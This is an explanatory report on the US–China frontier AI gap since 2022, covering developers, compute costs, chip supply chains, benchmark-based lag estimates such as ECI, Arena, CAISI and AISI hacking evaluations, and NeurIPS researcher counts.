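# China and the United States in frontier AI: researchers, computing power, chips, and changing views of the gap since 2022

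## What is being compared when people speak of a gap in frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models answer questions, write software and, increasingly, work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the competition as "fundamentally a two-country race". Officials, investors and researchers have argued about how far apart the two countries are since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the US government restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

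Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people measure different things. One analyst compares the models that companies sell, another counts chips or researchers, and a third looks at whether factories and hospitals use AI. A country can be far behind on one measure and close on another.

### The developers

Ten companies matter most for the comparison.

| Developer | Country | Models | Background |
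|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT | Runs ChatGPT; rents most of its computing power |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Rents most of its computing power |
| Google | US | Gemini | Its lab, Google DeepMind, draws on the parent company's chips |
| Meta | US | Muse, earlier Llama | Its lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, draws on the parent company's chips |
| xAI | US | Grok | Now part of SpaceX, which also rents computing power to rivals |
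| DeepSeek | China | V and R series | Start-up known for its R1 model of January 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Start-up with money from Alibaba and Tencent |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Online retail and cloud computing company |
| ByteDance | China | Seed | The company that created TikTok |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM | Began at Tsinghua University; listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |

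A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, explains that most Chinese labs publish theirs. Anyone with the hardware can then run and modify these open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) separates this from true open source, which also requires the training data and code. Publishing weights makes it a little harder to label models as American or Chinese. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that the American start-up Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

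### How a lab makes a frontier model

To build a model, staff and contractors first collect text, images and code, remove duplicates and harmful material, and label examples, which takes a lot of labour. In the next stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining therefore depends above all on data and computing power, or compute.

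Post-training makes the resulting model useful. Developers train it further on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automated check, such as a correct sum or working code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as needing a moderate amount of compute and a great deal of labour. A growing share of recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models reason for longer before they answer.

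Researchers matter most in the experiments that surround both stages. Before a lab commits to a large run, its staff test ideas at small scale, produce artificial training data and train models that the lab never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of a lab's research budget goes to the final run. They divide the number of calculations in a run by the useful speed of a chip to get chip-hours, then multiply by the rental price. Luong lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. On Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, running at a quarter of its peak speed and rented at $2 an hour, such a run would take about 17 million chip-hours and cost roughly $34 million.

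That figure is low, but it covers only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was about 12% at Zhipu and 23% at MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, on budgets of $216 million and $141 million over roughly the following year. The quoted "training cost" of one model is therefore a poor guide to the total cost of developing it. It may also be a poor guide to what a rival would need to spend, because a follower can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip many failed experiments. If so, followers should put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, though its share may be as low as 12% without its video models. Zhipu does not fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

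A finished model also needs compute to answer each user's question. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

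Compute is clearly the largest expense at both Anthropic and Zhipu. Epoch AI calculated from press reports and stock-market filings that research compute made up about 42% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, serving users another 28%, and staff and everything else 30%. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent 59% on research compute, 23% on staff and only 3% on serving users. The Anthropic figures rest on second-hand reports, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

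Start-ups must raise that money from investors, while Alibaba and Google can draw on profits from their older businesses. In June 2026, Moonshot was seeking $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*).

### From chip design to data centre

Compute comes from a supply chain that no single country controls.

1. **Design.** Engineers lay out the circuits of an AI processor. American companies lead, Nvidia above all, and Google designs chips for its own use. Huawei and Cambricon are the main Chinese designers.
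2. **Fabrication.** A factory prints the design onto silicon wafers. Taiwan holds this step through TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and most others. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy them and makes do with older equipment, which lowers its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.
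3. **Memory.** A processor sits idle unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, supplies the data. South Korea leads through SK Hynix and Samsung, with the American firm Micron behind them.
4. **Packaging.** Processor and memory go onto a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC does most of this work too, in Taiwan.
5. **Server.** Manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, assemble the packaged chips into racks, partly in factories in Mexico and the United States.
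6. **Data centre.** An operator connects thousands of servers and supplies power and cooling. American cloud companies own the largest share of the world's AI capacity. China's advantage at this step is electricity, where JPMorganChase sees its lead widening.

An "American" AI chip is therefore designed and often used in the United States, but made largely in Taiwan and South Korea. The United States can still influence manufacturing there through export controls, which require a licence to supply certain chips, tools or services to certain countries or companies. China has responded by trying to build nearly every step of the supply chain at home, as Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US House of Representatives.

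Comparing single chips can also be misleading. Huawei's processors are individually much weaker than Nvidia's, but its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of them. Chan says such systems have strong total performance but use more electricity for the same work.

### Why labs care about talent density

The other scarce input is people. Talent density means the share of an organisation's staff who are exceptionally able. If 30 people in a team of 100 are exceptional, its talent density is 30%. A team of 1,000 with 100 exceptional people has more than three times as many of them, but its density is only 10%.

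Many heads of AI labs would choose a small team over a large one. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he preferred 100 people who are all excellent and committed to 1,000 of whom 200 are. He argued that people in the smaller group trust each other and set a standard for one another, while managers of the larger group need procedures, safeguards and time to settle internal politics. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said on a 2025 earnings call, according to The Stack, that frontier research should be done by "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head".

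Limited compute strengthens the argument. A lab has a fixed stock of chips for experiments, so each additional researcher leaves less for the others, and a poorly chosen experiment takes capacity that a better researcher could have used. AI tools may strengthen it too. By January 2026 Zuckerberg was telling investors that one very talented person could now finish some projects that used to need big teams, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026).

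These views come from executives who were recruiting at the time, and none of them offered a measurement. Meta's history gives them some support. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, wrote in 2025 that the company had fallen behind despite almost unlimited money, and that Zuckerberg had recognized that it lacked talent and compute. The preference also exists in China. *The Thirty-Something Coup* (Zhou, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet LatePost that Zhou published in English, describes flat teams under technologists of about thirty at Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi.

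National head counts don't measure how concentrated researchers are or how many chips they have. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 exceptional researchers. In one country they work in five labs with plenty of chips, and in the other they are scattered over 200 companies and universities. The head counts are equal, but the first country is much better placed to build a frontier model. Counts of graduates are even cruder because they don't account for the quality of training, an objection that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2023) made to a US Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. Numbers still matter for a country in a way they may not for a single lab, because a larger pool of exceptional researchers can fill a larger number of dense teams.

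### Four gaps that people confuse

The gap in inputs covers researchers, chips and money. Analysts usually express it as a ratio, which varies widely depending on the definition. For 2025, Luong cites an estimate of at least $350 billion in AI capital spending by four American companies and less than $40 billion by China's major cloud providers, a ratio of about nine to one. Luong also cites an estimate of $98 billion for Chinese spending, which would bring the ratio below four to one. Compute is also hard to assign to a country because the owner of a chip is often not its user. If a Chinese company remotely uses rented chips in a Malaysian data centre, a count by location would credit that compute to Malaysia. A ratio of inputs also does not convert directly into a distance between models, because labs differ in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability they get from a given amount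 of compute.

A second gap is between the best models the two countries' labs have built, including unreleased ones. It probably matters most for military power and for using AI to speed up AI research, and outsiders know least about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies models that companies use only internally as a particular blind spot.

Outsiders can test the gap in released models. They usually express it as a lag, meaning the time since the leading country first reached the score of the follower's best current model. For instance, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. Release dates can distort such a figure. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while a Chinese lab finishes an equally good one in August and releases it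 at once. The lag in released models is one month, even though the Chinese lab reached that capability seven months later. If the Chinese lab instead held its model back, the lag in released models would overstate the gap.

The remaining gap concerns use across the economy, which Ding argues matters more for long-run growth than being first. Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, discussed in Wang's (2025) interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, argues that the countries that came out ahead in past industrial revolutions were those that spread technologies with very many uses, such as electricity, through their whole economies, and not necessarily those that monopolised the inventions. In the Senate testimony, Ding applied this idea to China by dividing the measures in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups. China's average world rank was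 13.8 on producing innovations and 47.2 on spreading them, against 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. Ding limited the claim to economic growth and allowed that being first may matter more for military power or control of supply chains. The figures also predate the Chinese government's "AI+" initiative, adopted in August 2025, which sets targets for the use of AI in industry, science and public services. Chan describes wide use, rather than human-level AI, as the goal of Chinese policymakers. If Ding is right, a country could gain a great deal from models some months behind the frontier, and a ranking of the best models would not show that gain.

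## How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between two and eight months behind the best released American ones. The estimates vary widely because analysts choose different tests and measure the lag in different ways. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led two broad indices, one from Epoch AI and one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Chinese models have come first on some narrower tests, such as designing web pages.

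### Two ways to count a lag

The lag defined earlier is backward-looking. It is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present score. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually mean the backward-looking lag, because the forward-looking lag requires a forecast.

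Suppose the leader scores 100 and has been gaining 2 points a month, while the follower scores 92. The leader passed 92 four months ago, so the backward-looking lag is four months. If the follower also gains 2 points a month, it will reach 100 in four months, so the forward-looking lag is also four months. If it gains only 1 point a month, the forward-looking lag is eight months. Estimating how long only American labs will have a dangerous or valuable capability requires the forward-looking lag, but most published estimates are backward-looking.

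### How Epoch AI scores a model

AI models face a great many tests, or benchmarks, and no model has taken all of them. Epoch AI combines the results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmarks as exam questions. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Together they predict a score:

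predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit models' actual scores. To fix the scale, it assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

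On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-5 should score 50% and a model with an ECI of 158 should score 69%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, they should score 95% and 98%. The eight-point difference in ECI almost disappears from the scores on the easier benchmark.

The ECI needs no hand-picked weights and works even when some results are missing. But it combines every skill into one number, so a model that codes well and fails at mathematics gets a middling score that describes neither skill. The scores are also highly uncertain. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3.

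### Is the lag seven months or four?

From 2023 to December 2025, the best Chinese model trailed the leading American model by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score and found when the leading American model last had the same score or a lower one, treating scores within one point as equal.

The lag was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. It was probably narrowest, at least until 2026, around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at release, which matches the time since OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and also finds the smallest gap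 around R1's release.

The history looks different on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses that index and finds that the open-weight lag was widest, at 9.8 months, with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. It shrank to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

Epoch AI's newer estimate is that open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points) from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Dividing 8 points by four months suggests that the frontier was advancing by 2 points a month.

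That speed looks too high. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so its scores rose by about 1 point a month. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, OpenAI's best score rose by 5.2 points, or about 1.2 a month.

The mismatch comes mostly from a lenient rule. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores many times from resampled test results. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model wins in at least 5% of those trials, so a model that is probably somewhat worse can still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. That implies 1.3 points a month, which fits the release history much better. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's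 score about five months earlier, in November 2025.

The two averages use different rules and cover different models, so they don't show that China has nearly halved its lag. Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, and its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at release by Raschka's count. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed by an average of about seven months over nearly the same period.

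### The US government's estimate of eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It concluded that the model was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

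CAISI also uses a form of item response theory, but applies it to individual tasks that a model either solves or fails. CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. The scores below compare V4 with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
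| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
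| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The models are an average of 4 points apart on six of the nine benchmarks and 35 points apart on the other three. CAISI's combined scores are 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4, on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

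The result depends heavily on those three benchmarks, which carry half the total weight of the nine. CAISI weights each field equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, while PortBench is half of the software field. CAISI built two of the three itself. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench because it is private, and CAISI inferred V4's hacking score from only part of the test. CAISI also ran the long tasks with a fixed budget of text and the agent built into Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models. This setup may not get the best performance from every model. CAISI is also an agency of the US government, one of the two competing governments.

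These objections cast doubt on the exact figure of eight months, but they don't explain away the gap. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that its copy of the model worked properly. The ARC Prize Foundation, a separate organisation, made the abstract puzzles. The LessWrong post found a similar pattern in a wider set of tests, with open models eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private questions and four to six months behind on public ones.

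### What does a 2.7% gap mean?

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, described the gap as "effectively closed", based on a 2.7% difference in Arena ratings in March 2026. Arena users enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives ratings of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

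A percentage of an Arena rating means very little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, users would prefer the same models just as often, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. Only the difference in points matters, and it converts into an expected win rate:

win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

With a 39-point gap, users would prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's in about 56% of comparisons. The two models are therefore close on everyday questions, but this result is much weaker evidence about tasks that take hours or mathematics that few voters can judge.

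The Next Web also compares the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in the share of benchmark questions that models answered correctly, which is a different unit, so the figures can't be compared directly to measure how much the gap shrank. In Arena ratings, however, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in the 2026 report.

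### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. It also ranked second on an index from another testing firm, Vals AI, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, which describes K3 as the closest open models had come to the frontier since R1.

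K3 also took first place in Arena's ranking for web-page code. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave* lists ratings of 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. That 48-point lead is slightly larger than the American lead in the AI Index and means K3 would win about 57% of head-to-head comparisons with Fable 5.

K3 looked weaker on other tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which a model acts through software tools). None tested hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI runs, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

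Kimi K3's biggest shortfall was in hacking. It scored 32.2% in a joint American and British evaluation, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

scaling01 used the first independent results to calculate an ECI of 155.5 for K3 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2). That score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which implies that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The same method applied to the Intelligence Index gave a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

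The forward-looking estimate was longer, at 11 months, with a 90% band of nine to 14 months. Anthropic had given selected organisations a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. Extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to reach that level in March 2027.

### The position in December 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. Raschka compares it with closed models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. The firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. In April, for instance, Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54. By July, according to Counterpoint Research, only two open models scored above 50,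 and Kimi K2.6 was not one of them.

On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro scored 337 on 3 December, behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so it was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind by 3 December. A backward-looking lag like this grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, so figures taken just after a Chinese release look best for China. At release, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95, which suggests that the leading Chinese labs have moved closer on this index. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

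Raschka's comparison covers only open-weight models, so it leaves out Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. Alibaba launched it in November without publishing its weights and claimed that it rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Bloomberg reported. DeepSeek V4 shows how far a developer's claims can differ from outside tests.

The American frontier has also moved quickly on the ECI. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 at 166, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top spot. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. Fable 5 had scored 160 five months before, so Anthropic's best released model gained almost 3 points a month.

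K3.1 Pro probably passed 161 earlier than scaling01 had forecast. If it also matches Fable 5.1 on the ECI, its score is 166. But Kimi K3's ECI was about 3 points lower than scaling01 had predicted from its Artificial Analysis score, and the same adjustment would put K3.1 Pro at 163, 11 points behind Fable 5.2. Closing that gap would take nearly ten months at the 13.8 points a year scaling01 found for Moonshot, or about five months at the pace from K3 to K3.1 Pro. This calculation builds one rough estimate on another, but it shows that a model that reaches a competitor's earlier level three months late may need considerably longer than three months to reach the competitor's current level.

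Models can also be compared by their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to estimates from the evaluation organisation METR and found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. This gap means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, so a typical open model would have one of about seven.

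Mozilla also found that the horizon of open models doubled every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But scaling01 puts the doubling time for software tasks at roughly four months, and if that figure is used for closed models, open models are improving barely faster.

The lag is longer in hacking than on the general indices. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, matching the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 still built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

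In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, so K3.1 Pro was about four to five months behind at its release. Neither model completed the hardest network.

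### Why the measures disagree

The same Chinese model can look nearly level or most of a year behind, depending on the test.

| Chinese model | Measure | Lag at release or evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks | About 8 months | CAISI |
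| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3 | ECI for cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 64 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's simulated networks | About 4 to 5 months | AISI |

Saturated tests explain part of this. Once every good model scores above 90% on a benchmark, it can no longer separate them, as happened with the competition mathematics tests that CAISI used. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore divides the history into eras, each with its own benchmarks. An index that heavily weights tests from an earlier era will show a small gap regardless of the labs' progress.

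Labs can also train their models on questions similar to those in the public benchmarks customers look at, so that scores rise faster than general ability. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, may have a similar effect. Epoch AI considers training towards public benchmarks a plausible reason why open models do worse on private ones, and warns that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

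But secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation. V4's largest deficit in the CAISI evaluation was on a hacking benchmark that CAISI does not list as private, with challenges drawn from a university's training platform. Private tests also tend to be newer and harder, so they would show a larger gap even if nobody had trained towards the public ones. Testing whether such training explains the gap would require public and private questions of equal difficulty.

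Long tasks also widen the gap, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. For a model that gets each step right 98% of the time, the rates are 82% and 13%. The Intelligence Index includes agentic work, but scaling01 objects that agents and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight. Kimi K3 did very well on that combination and much worse on hacking and hard mathematics, so an average across these skills depends heavily on how they are weighted.

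### Unreleased models and open mathematical problems

Comparing models by release date understated Anthropic's lead in 2026. According to scaling01, its staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, but the public didn't get a model of similar strength, Fable 5, until June, three and a half months later. Chinese labs may also hold models back, but scaling01 suspects that American labs spend perhaps a month longer on safety tests.

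Solutions to open mathematical problems give a partial view of the models labs have not released. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and in November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both described by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. According to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December.

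No Chinese lab appears to have announced a comparable result. Kimi K3's weak score on FrontierMath suggests that a difference in ability is part of the reason, and compute is probably another part. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent. A Chinese lab with an equally good model would still need enough chips to run a search of that size.

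## Who has more top AI researchers, and where do they work?

More leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, at least if "leading" means publishing at NeurIPS, a highly selective machine learning conference. In the largest available sample of NeurIPS authors, 41% worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. In 2019, the shares were 11% and 59%. There is less evidence about the staff of frontier labs, a smaller group who publish much less.

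### The NeurIPS counts

Most claims about "top AI talent" go back to a method from MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025. Its researchers drew a random sample of papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal pages and university websites. They recorded where each person earned a first degree, attended graduate school and worked at the time, and treated the country of the first degree as the country of origin. A person with a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a PhD from Carnegie Mellon and a job at Google counts as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States. If that person later joins the Chinese company Moonshot, the method puts them in the same category as a classmate who never left China.

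The 2019 sample covered 175 of 1,428 accepted papers and 675 authors (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). MacroPolo repeated the exercise for 2022. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series with *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, September 2026). They used career histories that authors enter themselves on OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions. AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The new sample has more than 10,000 authors, about 40% of everyone who had a paper at the 2025 conference.

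| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | about 18% | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2022 share of top researchers with first degrees from American universities comes from WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*. Sources differ slightly on where top researchers worked that year. Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% for the United States and 28% for China, so the American share may have fallen by 8 points since then instead of 12.

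The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*, another analysis of NeurIPS authors, supports this. The share of authors who had started out in China rose from 29% in 2019 to 51% in 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Nearly 70% of the Chinese-educated authors had remained in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, and about three-fifths had continued their studies there.

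The Economist's 51% is lower than the 57% in the Carnegie sample, possibly because Ma and Yang could use only authors with full career histories on OpenReview. If Chinese researchers fill in their profiles more completely than others, the Carnegie sample would contain too many of them. A 6-point error of this kind could remove most of China's 7-point lead by workplace, so it's safer to say that the two countries are close and that China has risen very quickly than to say which is ahead.

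### A falling share of a much bigger conference

The American share fell even though the number of US-based authors grew. The 2019 sample had 3.9 authors per paper, which implies roughly 5,500 authors for the whole conference. The 2025 conference had 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers. If the samples represent all authors, the number working in the United States rose from about 3,200 to 8,700, and the number in China from about 600 to 10,500. These totals are rough because the 2019 figure counts some people twice, but they show that China gained share mainly by adding researchers faster than the United States did.

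"Elite" may also be too strong a word for NeurIPS authors. Ma and Yang call them the "Navy Seals" of the field, but there are now nearly five times as many as in 2019. Some of the growth reflects a larger field with more good researchers. Even so, a paper at the conference distinguishes its authors less than it used to, and a lead among 25,000 people is weak evidence of a lead among the best few hundred.

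China's lead is even larger in broader counts. In 2020, Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with about 500,000 at American universities, according to 凤凰网. The same article cites figures from Digital Science, a research data company, showing 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States.

China leads the United States by about 3.4 to one among new graduates and 3.6 to one among active AI researchers, but only 1.2 to one among NeurIPS authors. The lead shrinks greatly as selection becomes stricter. It might disappear or reverse at an even stricter threshold, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

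Nine of the ten universities that had educated the most NeurIPS authors were Chinese, according to an Economist analysis reported by 凤凰网. Tsinghua had taught 4% of all authors as undergraduates, compared with 1% for MIT, the highest-ranked American university.

### Do Chinese researchers in America stay there?

Top AI researchers who move from China to the United States mostly stay. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 people who had taken their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. That is a loss of a little over 2% a year.

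Of the 87 researchers, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. More than half of the company researchers worked for one of seven technology giants, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Sheehan told KrASIA (*Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*) that America's success in keeping these people was "honestly quite surprising".

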